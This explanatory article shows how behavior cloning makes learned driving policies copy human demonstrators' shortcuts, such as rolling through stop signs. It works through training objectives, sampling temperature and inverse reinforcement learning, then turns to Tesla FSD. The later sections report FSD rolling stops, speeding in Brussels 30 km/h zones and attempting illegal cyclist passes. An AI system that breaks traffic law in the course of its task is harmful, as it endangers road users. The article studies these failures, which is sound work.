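# How imitation learning absorbs the shortcuts and norm violations of human demonstrators

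## What imitation learning is and three ways a copy goes wrong

Imitation learning trains a machine to reproduce behavior that someone has demonstrated. A person drives a car, or steers a robot arm by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a program to the recordings, so that similar sensor readings lead to similar actions. Engineers use this method when a task is easier to show than to specify. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can write down the right action for every situation, that a robot may exploit a badly designed reward, and that learning by trial and error can be costly or unsafe.

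The demonstrator is the person, or sometimes another program, whose actions the machine copies. A demonstration records one run as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that the learner is generally meant to replicate the demonstrator, not to do better, and warn that a flawed demonstrator can pass errors on.

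Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses recordings of a demonstrator to train a policy, the clone, to predict what the demonstrator did given each observation. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the usual procedure splits the recordings into single observation-action pairs, shuffles them and treats each as independent of the rest. The idea goes back to Widrow and Smith in 1964, according to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), and was applied to driving in the 1980s with ALVINN, a network that turned images of the road into steering commands.

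### What the training objective rewards

Write *o* for an observation, *a* for the demonstrator's action, and π_θ(*a* | *o*) for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters θ gives to that action. Behavior cloning searches for the parameters that maximize the average log-probability of the N recorded actions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

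The logarithm is zero when the policy gave the recorded action a probability of one, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. To see which policy wins, take a single observation that occurs many times in the data, and write π_D for the demonstrators' own distribution of actions there. The average then splits in two:

$$\sum_a \pi_D(a \mid o)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = -H(\pi_D) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

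H is the entropy of the demonstrators' behavior, a measure of how varied it is, and training cannot change it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Maximizing the log-probability is therefore the same as minimizing this divergence. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) gives this equivalence as the standard formulation. A policy gets the best possible score when it does each thing exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

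For its *Driver Behavior Study*, the cycling advocacy group Bicycle Colorado used cameras and image-analysis software to watch 37 stop signs at sites where residents had raised safety concerns. The group's summary, *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations*, reports that 44.5% of vehicles did not properly stop. If those drivers were the demonstrators, and their only choices were to stop or roll through, a clone that rolled 44.5% of the time would get an average log-probability of about −0.69, the highest score available. A clone that rolled only 1% of the time would score about −2.05, so training would push it toward the drivers' rate. A policy that gave rolling a probability of zero would score minus infinity at the first driver who rolled. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains that the direction of the divergence minimized by this kind of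 training generally favors policies that cover everything the demonstrators did over policies that settle on one way of doing it.

The clone learns to match the demonstrator's action for each observation separately, so it also learns the circumstances in which a habit appears. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a collection of studies on a bicycle-law website, quotes McKelvie and Schamer's 1988 finding that compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were around. A clone with a good view of the junction would learn to stop for cross-traffic and roll through when the road is empty.

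Networks and datasets are finite, so real clones only approach this optimum. What a clone learns also depends on the form of its output. For continuous actions such as speed, many systems output one number and minimize its squared distance from the recorded one, which makes the demonstrators' average the best answer. If half of the demonstrators stop at the line and half cross it at 10 km/h, the clone crosses without stopping at 5 km/h, a speed none of them chose.

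### Scoring against recordings, and letting the policy act

The easy way to test a clone is to hold some demonstrations back from training and measure how well it predicts the actions in them. This is open-loop evaluation, in which the recording determines the next observation whatever the policy outputs. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's action takes effect, and the next observation depends on where it led. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes both modes in nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from real driving. In open-loop mode, the car follows the logged path, and the score measures how similar the planner's output is to the human's path. In closed-loop mode, the planner controls the car, and the score covers severe failures, efficiency and comfort.

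Low error on held-out demonstrations does not show that a clone can handle the situations its own mistakes would create, because the test includes only observations that a demonstrator reached. It also does not show that the demonstrator's actions were good, because the score counts those actions as correct.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of ordinary turns, shows how large the gap can get. The researchers tested leading driving models, four of which also had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades short plans made from recorded positions. On NAVSIM's turns, those four produced successful plans 86 to 95% of the time under a strict rule. When they had to drive turns themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9 and 68% of the time, depending on the model and the simulator, under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed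 88 to 100% of the time. The two benchmarks use different turns, but a difference in scenery is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the researchers also ruled out rendering artefacts as its cause.

The same problem occurs with robot arms. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 trials on the real arm. The variant with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 trials of 110. In 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest position. No held-out demonstration could contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The ranking by error reversed the ranking by success partly because Cowling had to score different policies over different stretches of future action. But two policies scored over the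 same stretch had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), and with the full set of training demonstrations one succeeded in 38% of trials and the other in 73%.

Open-loop scores can still be useful, depending on what they measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Across seven systems, distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from chance in so small a group. Across eight systems, an open-loop score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score, though some systems still ranked differently on the two.

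*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low validation loss "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of driving ability, but "necessary" looks too strong for some modern policies. Three of Cowling's four policy types learn by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, so their validation loss measures how well they make those repairs. Cowling tracked this loss through training for two of the three, and it rose two- to fivefold while the error in the actions the policies produced held steady or fell by as much as 29%.

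### One car at one stop sign

A driving model trained to imitate ordinary drivers can go wrong in three different ways as it approaches a stop sign on an empty street.

The learned policy may slow to walking pace and roll across the stop line, because that is what the drivers did. Since this is accurate copying, the roll gets full marks in an open-loop test. It loses marks in a closed-loop test only if the score includes traffic law. The policy copies lesser habits too. Santana mentions demonstrators who overshoot turns, hesitate or move jerkily, and notes that even perfect imitation of them can perform badly.

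The car may also fail to brake at all, because its camera can see the dashboard and the clone has learned to brake only when its own brake light is on. This is causal confusion, which means relying on a spurious cue, one that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. Suppose the recorded approach lasts 100 frames and the driver brakes for the last 30, with the light coming on one frame after the driver presses the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches the driver in 99 of the 100 frames. But when the clone drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the clone never starts braking. Shortcuts like this can do very well in open-loop tests. Wang and colleagues recount an earlier result in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores on a standard driving dataset.

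In the last case, the clone steers slightly wrong a block before the sign. The car is now half a metre out of its lane, with a view of the curb and the sign that no driver recorded, since the drivers kept to the lane. The clone's next action is therefore closer to a guess, and can leave the car in a situation even less like the demonstrations. This build-up of mistakes is called compounding error. It results from distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the clone meets, which many authors call covariate shift. Gao and colleagues measured a similar effect inside junctions. From positions on the human's drive, one model's plan strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3% of frames. When the model drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%.

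These cases differ in whether the demonstrator would have done the same thing in the clone's place. On the empty street the drivers would have rolled through too, so a clone that does so has succeeded at its training objective. Causal confusion and compounding error are failures to match the demonstrator, because a driver would have braked at the sign even with the brake light dark, and would have steered back after finding the car half a metre out of its lane. These failures appear once the clone acts. The objective allows them because, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* observes, behavior cloning fits the demonstrator's actions in given situations and does nothing directly to match which situations come up. More recordings of the same drivers may reduce both failures, but will only bring the clone's rate of rolling through closer to the drivers' own.

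Researchers disagree about the line between causal confusion and compounding error. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* presents evidence that distribution shift is often the result of a policy picking the wrong cause. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) instead treat the supposed causal problem as a form of distribution shift, which gets worse when a policy's decisions feed back into its own inputs. The brake light example fits their description fairly well. In the recorded approach, only one frame shows a nearby sign with the brake light off, but when the clone drives, every frame near the sign does. The distinction still matters in practice, because covering the dashboard would fix the car that waits for its brake light but not the car that has left its lane.

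Actual failures can also mix the types. Cowling's motionless arm had learned from recordings that began with an idle stretch before the demonstrator moved. The pause was harmless for the demonstrator, who then did the task. But when a policy copies the pause, the scene stays the same as the one in which the demonstrator waited, so the policy keeps waiting. When Cowling cut the idle stretches from the training data, successes rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70.

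### Usual practice and the stated rule

Calling a rolled stop an error requires a standard from outside the recordings. That standard could be usual practice, meaning what most people do, or the stated rule, and the two differ at stop signs. *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, an observational study of California drivers, examined stop signs partly because their wording is "simply and unambiguously" an order to stop, backed by a section of the state's vehicle code. If 85% of drivers roll through an empty junction, rolling is the usual practice there and also a norm violation, meaning behavior that breaks a law, a rule or an accepted standard for the task.

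The behavior cloning objective contains only the counts. A pair of observation and action doesn't include whether the action was lawful or why it was taken. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) makes a related point about driving data: a recorded path does not by itself identify the traffic-light or stop-line state that determined the correct action. A 1986 study by McKelvie, also quoted in *Stop Sign Compliance*, found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was near and only slowed when the road seemed clear. It attributed this to risky decision-making rather than adherence to the law. A clone trained on such drivers learns to roll through the stop. It can also learn the look to the left that made the roll tolerable, but only if the recordings captured that look.

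The standard for judging a clone should depend on its purpose. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists distribution shift, compounding errors and causal confusion among the weaknesses of behavior cloning, but not accurate copying. That is reasonable in a review about simulating human traffic, because a simulated driver who rolls through stop signs is realistic. The same behavior is a traffic offence in a real car on a public road.

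Each failure has its own remedies. To counter accurate copying of bad demonstrations, developers need information about quality or legality. They filter out poor demonstrations, give them less weight, label them, or add a score for following the rules. They counter causal confusion by removing or masking the spurious cue, or by intervening on the inputs to find out which ones matter. They counter compounding error by adding recordings of recoveries, or by using interactive correction, as in DAgger, where a person supplies the right action in situations the learner itself has reached. A remedy for one failure may not fix another. If the person correcting the car also rolls through stop signs, the corrections will teach it to return to its lane but also to roll through stop signs.

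## When copied mistakes cancel out and when they persist

A driving dataset usually comes from many people, and a clone trained on all of them does not learn to drive like any one of them. Suppose *k* demonstrators contribute equally, and write π_i(*a* | *o*) for the probability that demonstrator *i* takes action *a* given observation *o*. The clone with the best training score matches their average:

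$$\pi_D(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(a \mid o)$$

This average includes every demonstrator's mistakes, each made less likely by the demonstrators who did not make it. How many of those mistakes the clone repeats on the road depends on how it turns its probabilities into an action, which engineers can often change after training.

### Sampling, taking the likeliest action, and averaging

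A clone that always takes the most likely action drops whatever the minority of demonstrators did, good or bad. If 5 of 1,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign end in a full stop, roughly the share Tesla has given for human drivers, a well-fitted clone gives stopping a probability of 0.5%. It stops 0.5% of the time if it samples, meaning that it picks an action at random according to its probabilities, and never stops if it always takes the most likely action. If 90% of the drivers had stopped, a clone that samples would break the law on 10% of its approaches, and a clone that takes the most likely action would never break it.

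Engineers can also choose something in between. They set a temperature τ, which sharpens or flattens the learned probabilities before the clone samples:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid o) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid o)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the clone's action probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches 0, the clone gets closer to always taking the most likely action. If 90% of drivers came to a full stop, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the clone's violations from 10% to 1.2%. If only 0.5% did, the same temperature cuts its full stops from one in 200 approaches to about one in 40,000.

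These calculations treat each approach as a single decision. A clone that draws a new speed ten times a second could begin to brake and then stop braking halfway. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that, partly for this reason, recent methods typically predict a short sequence of future actions at once.

A clone that minimizes squared error outputs the demonstrators' average speed, as in the earlier example of the clone that crossed the line at 5 km/h. Now suppose 60% of drivers stop and 40% roll across the line at 8 km/h. The expected squared error of a predicted speed *v* is

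$$0.6\,v^2 + 0.4\,(v-8)^2$$

which is lowest at the average, *v* = 3.2 km/h. The error there is 15.36, against 25.6 for a full stop and 38.4 for rolling at 8 km/h. So the clone crosses the line at 3.2 km/h every time, a speed nobody demonstrated. Most of the drivers obeyed the law and the clone never does. Minimizing the absolute error instead would produce the median speed, which here is a full stop.

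Averaging can also make a policy fail completely. Datres and colleagues recorded demonstrations of a surgical robot grasping tissue in two distinct ways. A policy that output a single action averaged the two and never succeeded. It also scored zero on four simulated navigation tasks, because the average of several routes around an obstacle can run straight through it. Another policy lost one of the two grasps during training, always used the other, and succeeded 85% of the time. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) warns that a network trained on driving data may likewise output an undesirable average or settle on the dominant behavior.

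It is less clear how often averaging does harm in practice. Datres and colleagues estimated that five common simulated benchmarks contain between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct ways of acting in a given situation, and single-output policies performed competitively on them. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) similarly questions whether policies that learn a whole distribution of actions learn several distinct ones on popular benchmarks. Averaging helps when drivers differ only by small wobbles to either side of the lane center, because the wobbles cancel, but averaging stopping and rolling produces a third behavior that differs from both.

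Datres and colleagues treat every demonstrated way of acting as valid, so they count losing one as a defect. But when some drivers stop at a stop sign and others roll through, losing one behavior could be an improvement, provided that the clone loses the rolling. The loss can also be unintentional. The analysis by Datres and colleagues suggests that a policy trained with ACT, a robot-learning method, will probably keep only one way of acting with one training penalty at its default strength. Engineers who think their clone reproduces the full range of human behavior may have one that follows the majority.

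### When the copy beats the people it copied

A clone that samples from the mixture cannot outperform its best demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence*. If every action has a reward that measures its quality, the clone's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The proof assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the data in every situation.

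Taking the most likely action can do better, because it works like a majority vote. In Condorcet's jury theorem, as Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* states it, voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards one as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

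With more than two options, the right action only has to be more common than any single wrong one, so it doesn't need a majority. Zhang and colleagues consider a demonstrator who picks an action at random with probability ρ and otherwise takes the best one. With 30 legal chess moves, one best move and ρ = 0.9, the demonstrator plays the best move 13% of the time and each other move 3% of the time. A clone that always takes the most likely action would play the best move every time, even though the demonstrator errs 87% of the time.

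Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each with a random 20% of the facts right and the rest wrong, and trained a small language model on text the experts generated. The model was right over 80% of the time when it always gave its most likely answer, because about 20 experts agreed on each true answer while the other 80 gave many different false ones. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

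Copying improves on the demonstrators when the right action is the most common one in the situations that matter and the clone takes the action it predicts is most likely. The right action is more likely to be the most common when demonstrators make mistakes independently, because they then rarely choose the same wrong action.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in human play. They took about a billion chess games from Lichess, an online server, and trained models with 50 million parameters on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict each game as text, one character at a time, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or a score for good moves. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

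At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 in the same positions raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, this raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. These results are consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, each in their own way.

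The model with a rating cap of 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In common positions, stronger players' moves were indeed less varied. This evidence is thin because it comes from three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so there is no literal vote among players' moves, and the network has to generalize from similar positions.

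Other chess research suggests that some errors cancel out and others persist. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a different model with almost the same name, calls low-rated play "stochastic and inconsistent", and errors of that kind cancel out. But *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a model that predicts human moves at a given skill level, reports a bigger improvement over the model's predecessor on blunders and errors than on the best moves. If a model can predict a blunder from the position and the players' ratings, the blunder is at least partly a shared tendency. If the blunder is also the most common move in that position, lowering the temperature makes the clone play it every time.

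### Habits that most demonstrators share

Rolling through a stop sign is one such shared tendency. Drivers do it for similar reasons: the road looks empty, they are in a hurry, and no police car is in sight. Spiekermann calls the independence assumption "highly problematic" even for voters, and it is no more plausible for drivers responding to the same scene.

A clone that always takes the most likely action copies what most drivers do in each situation, even when most drivers in the whole dataset do something else. Most vehicles in Bicycle Colorado's recordings stopped properly, but if compliance on empty roads is only 15%, as in McKelvie and Schamer's study, a clone that can see the junction will roll through every empty one, while the drivers did so 85% of the time. In the example with 5 stops in 1,000 approaches, the clone would never stop, so it would be worse than every driver even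 if each of them stopped only once in 200 approaches.

More recordings of the same drivers would not change this, but more varied drivers would help if the careful ones supplied more of the data in the situations where others are careless. For two demonstrators *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that a clone that samples can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[(r_a(o) - r_b(o))\,(g_a(o) - g_b(o))\big] > 0$$

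where r_a(*o*) is the quality of *a*'s actions given observation *o*, and g_a(*o*) is the probability that data for *o* came from *a*. The better demonstrator in a situation must also tend to be the one who supplies more of the data for it.

Text can have this property, since lawyers write more about law than other people do. In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave simulated experts separate specialties and made them write mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model answered almost perfectly, though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Driving data has no obvious equivalent, because careful drivers don't pass through empty junctions more often than careless ones. Developers would have to create the imbalance by reweighting the data.

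### Why behavior does not settle what people want

A system might avoid copying a bad habit if it learned what drivers want instead of what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by inferring a reward function that would explain the recorded behavior. The function scores each action in each situation, and the system then looks for the actions that score highest. If drivers want to obey the law and roll through stop signs out of carelessness, a system that pursued their goal would stop. But the same recordings could come from drivers who would rather save three seconds than obey the law.

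Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone cannot resolve this ambiguity. Behavior depends on a reward function R and on a planner *p*, the process that turns what a person wants into what they do, including every bias and lapse. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if it does so by ignoring the reward. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

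Three of the explanations that always fit are absurd. Applied to a driver, they are:

- The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The driver wants only to perform the exact actions they perform, and chooses them perfectly.
- The driver wants to avoid those exact actions, and always makes the worst choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not favor the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the behavior can also generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to a description of the behavior, so they are close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation, they argue, is longer because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and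 when it applies. They also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behavior unchanged. A person who pursues a goal fairly well therefore looks exactly like a person who pursues the opposite goal very badly, and the two descriptions are almost equally long.

The weaker part of the argument is the conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. People's real goals and reasoning produce their behavior, so describing them might also be the shortest way to describe the behavior. A similar argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because it is always about as simple as the correct one, and a difference of a few characters of code is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

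Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversal with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and trust the odds on her cards, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite goals produce the same call. An observer could tell them apart by reading the procedure in Alice's head, if anyone knew what its parts stood for. Otherwise the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, which no one can learn from observation alone.

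In simulation, even modest assumptions about how demonstrators plan can help considerably in inferring their goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated demonstrators who moved around small grids towards rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some also acted with random noise. The researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and trained a network to learn both the planner and the rewards. They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

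The learned planner scored about 85 to 86% when it started out close to rational, and 89.5% when the researchers instead gave the network the true goals for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. Without either kind of help, it scored around zero. Assuming that demonstrators were perfectly rational gave 67%, and assuming that they were rational with random noise gave 80%. Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned less well than an exact planning model. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, the exact model scored 98%, compared with about 86% for the learned ones.

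A known bias can make it easier to infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one and so reveals which it is. But in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that behavior is generally not enough to determine the best policy for people who discount the future hyperbolically, a pattern that can lead them to choose a small immediate gain over a larger later one. Their paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far real behavior can depart from the standard models before the inferred goal is wrong.

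Three methods each add outside information to the demonstrations. *GRAIL* (2026) learns a separate policy for each goal from demonstrations labelled with their goals. In a simulated grid where demonstrators had habitual routes, it identified the goal perfectly from 20 to 40% of a path, because the labels had already linked each habit to its goal. A method that scored only the quality of each step could fail there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds the reward functions that fit each of several imperfect demonstrators, given how far each one falls short of the best behavior, and keeps those that fit them all. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the demonstrator starts out acting poorly and improves with experience.

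Any of these assumptions could go wrong at a stop sign. If experienced drivers stop less often than beginners, a method that treats experience as a sign of skill will infer that drivers were trying to learn to roll through. A method that assumes drivers are nearly rational will infer from 995 rolls in 1,000 approaches that they would rather save time than stop. That inference may well be correct, but a car that pursued the drivers' goal perfectly would then still break the law, because the vehicle code requires a stop regardless of what drivers want.

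## Rolling stops and speeding learned from human drivers

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, is probably the best-documented product on public roads that learned to drive from people. It steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways while a human driver watches and stays responsible. FSD has rolled through stop signs for two reasons: at first because engineers had written a rule that allowed it, and later because a neural network had learned to do it from human drivers.

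### A written rule and a learned habit

In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 US cars because a feature let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to the recall report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, the feature worked only if the driver had switched it on, the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Because engineers had written the behavior into the software, they could remove it with an update.

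Version 12 of the software had no such rule to remove. In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running a test version. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had almost none of them (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). It had no explicit instruction to stop at stop signs, because the network learned from video of people driving Teslas. At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

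The car seems to have copied human drivers accurately. It slowed down, so it probably hadn't missed the sign, and then rolled through, as Elluswamy said almost everyone does. His figure for full stops is far below the 55.5% of vehicles that stopped properly in Bicycle Colorado's recordings. The gap is most likely due to how a stop is defined, since a car's log can record a 1 km/h crawl that an observer would count as a stop.

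Elluswamy's figure also suggests why Tesla had to deliberately train its network to stop fully. If 0.5% of recorded approaches end in a full stop, each of those recordings needs 199 times the weight of a rolling stop for full stops to make up half of what the network learns from, and 1,791 times the weight for them to make up 90%.

### Whose driving the network copies

Tesla describes its training in *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators named after the EU procedure for approving technology that existing rules do not allow. Tesla says the network "learns patterns and behaviors that imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and lists following traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. It also argues that a system that picks its path by probabilistic optimization does not fit deterministic regulations.

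How well a driving system trained by imitation obeys traffic rules depends on how well its demonstrators obey them. In Europe, Tesla addressed this by employing trained operators, who drove 1,953,566 miles manually to collect labelled training data.

How much the operators help depends on their own violation rate and on their share of the training data. In 2025, customers in North America manually drove Teslas with active safety features about 25 billion miles, and the operators' total is less than 0.01% of that. Tesla can train on only a small part of all this driving, and which part it selects matters more than the number of miles. Musk made a similar point during the 2023 drive, when he said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving.

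People who label the recordings can also affect what the network learns. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla video labellers in 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. Quartz quotes the original story, in which some workers said Tesla had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality". These are workers' recollections, and a labeller sees only part of the training process. But if they are right, some violations come from a company's decision about which rules to teach, and on the road these would look the same as habits copied from drivers.

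### Stop signs and bus lanes in six cities

Tesla tested the system on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. Safety drivers completed 611 runs, and Tesla scored each encounter with a junction, sign or crossing separately. Tesla says it had not trained the network on these routes.

| Encounter | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
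| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.66% |
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.22% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.51% |
| Highway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.08% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.94% |
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.85% |

The system failed about nine times as often at stop signs as at intersections. People break the rules at stop signs and in bus lanes to save time, so the failures there are consistent with the system copying human drivers. Copying explains the failures at highway exits less well, because drivers don't habitually miss their exits.

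In the daytime results, a single route appears to account for 58 of the 61 bus-lane failures and 69 of the 121 stop-sign failures, while two other routes had no bus-lane failures in 366 tests. This clustering could mean that the network misread a few particular signs or markings, although drivers in some cities may also respect bus lanes less. The cars passed the same signs repeatedly, about four or five per run, so the 2,707 stop-sign tests are much weaker evidence than tests at 2,707 different signs would be.

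A test counted as a failure if the safety driver intervened, either for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. The car could therefore pass after rolling through a stop at walking pace if the driver let it go, and fail if the driver took over because it braked late or hesitated. The share of signs at which the car stopped fully could be higher or lower than 92.94%. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of the tests.

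### The speed a driver allows and the speed a network chooses

Tesla also asked European regulators to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic makes a higher speed appropriate. Two functions in the European version can lead to speeding, and only one involves a choice by the driver.

Speed Offset lets the driver set how far above the detected limit the car may go. This margin could be up to 50% when Finland's transport regulator assessed the system in June (Traficom, 2026). The margin sets a maximum speed, not a target, and the car adjusts its speed to the situation within that maximum. In a 30 km/h zone, a 50% margin allows up to 45 km/h.

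The other function, Contextual Max Speed, adjusts the car's maximum speed to surrounding traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The driver doesn't choose a number, so the car's software decides whether to exceed the detected limit. The function's name doesn't indicate how much of that decision comes from imitating human drivers and how much from other programming.

In the US, version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced the speed setting that drivers chose themselves with fixed profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, according to an Electrek columnist. The driver picks a profile, and the software uses it to set the speed for each road.

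To support its request, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments from its European test fleet and excluded those at very low speeds, leaving 680. In 98% of these, the car was travelling at or below the median speed of nearby traffic going the same way. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

Tesla chose only moments when the car was already above its detected limit and had at least one other vehicle ahead or behind. The study therefore can't show how often the car speeds, or what it does on an empty road. A car following another vehicle also can't go faster than it for long without hitting it, so any car that avoids collisions would do fairly well on this measure. The detected limit may have been wrong, and the car may have been driving legally in some of the 680 cases. In others, the whole line of traffic may have been speeding.

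### Copying people or misreading the road

A self-driving car can break a rule because it learned to from human drivers, or because it failed to detect that the rule applied. It can be hard to tell which, as in a Belgian road-safety group's test around Brussels in September 2026. *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Tesla exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) adds that it also tried to overtake cyclists where this is illegal.

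Accounts of the test differ on why the car sped. Machnig (2026), in *Tesla FSD*, reports that the car recognized the 30 km/h zones but still often drove at 44. According to the headline of Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the system often misread the limit. Both accounts could be true if the car misread the limit on some streets and ignored it on others.

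A car driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone may have mistaken it for a 50 km/h zone. It may instead be using the margin over the limit set by its driver, since the largest margin allows 45 km/h, or copying human drivers, who may drive at about that speed on those streets. A log of the detected limit would show whether the car had misread the sign. If it hadn't, testers could repeat the drive with several margins. If the car always drove near the maximum allowed, the margin would explain its speed. If it settled at the same speed under different margins, that speed would come from the car's own driving policy, and a street-by-street match with local drivers' speeds would make copying the most likely explanation.

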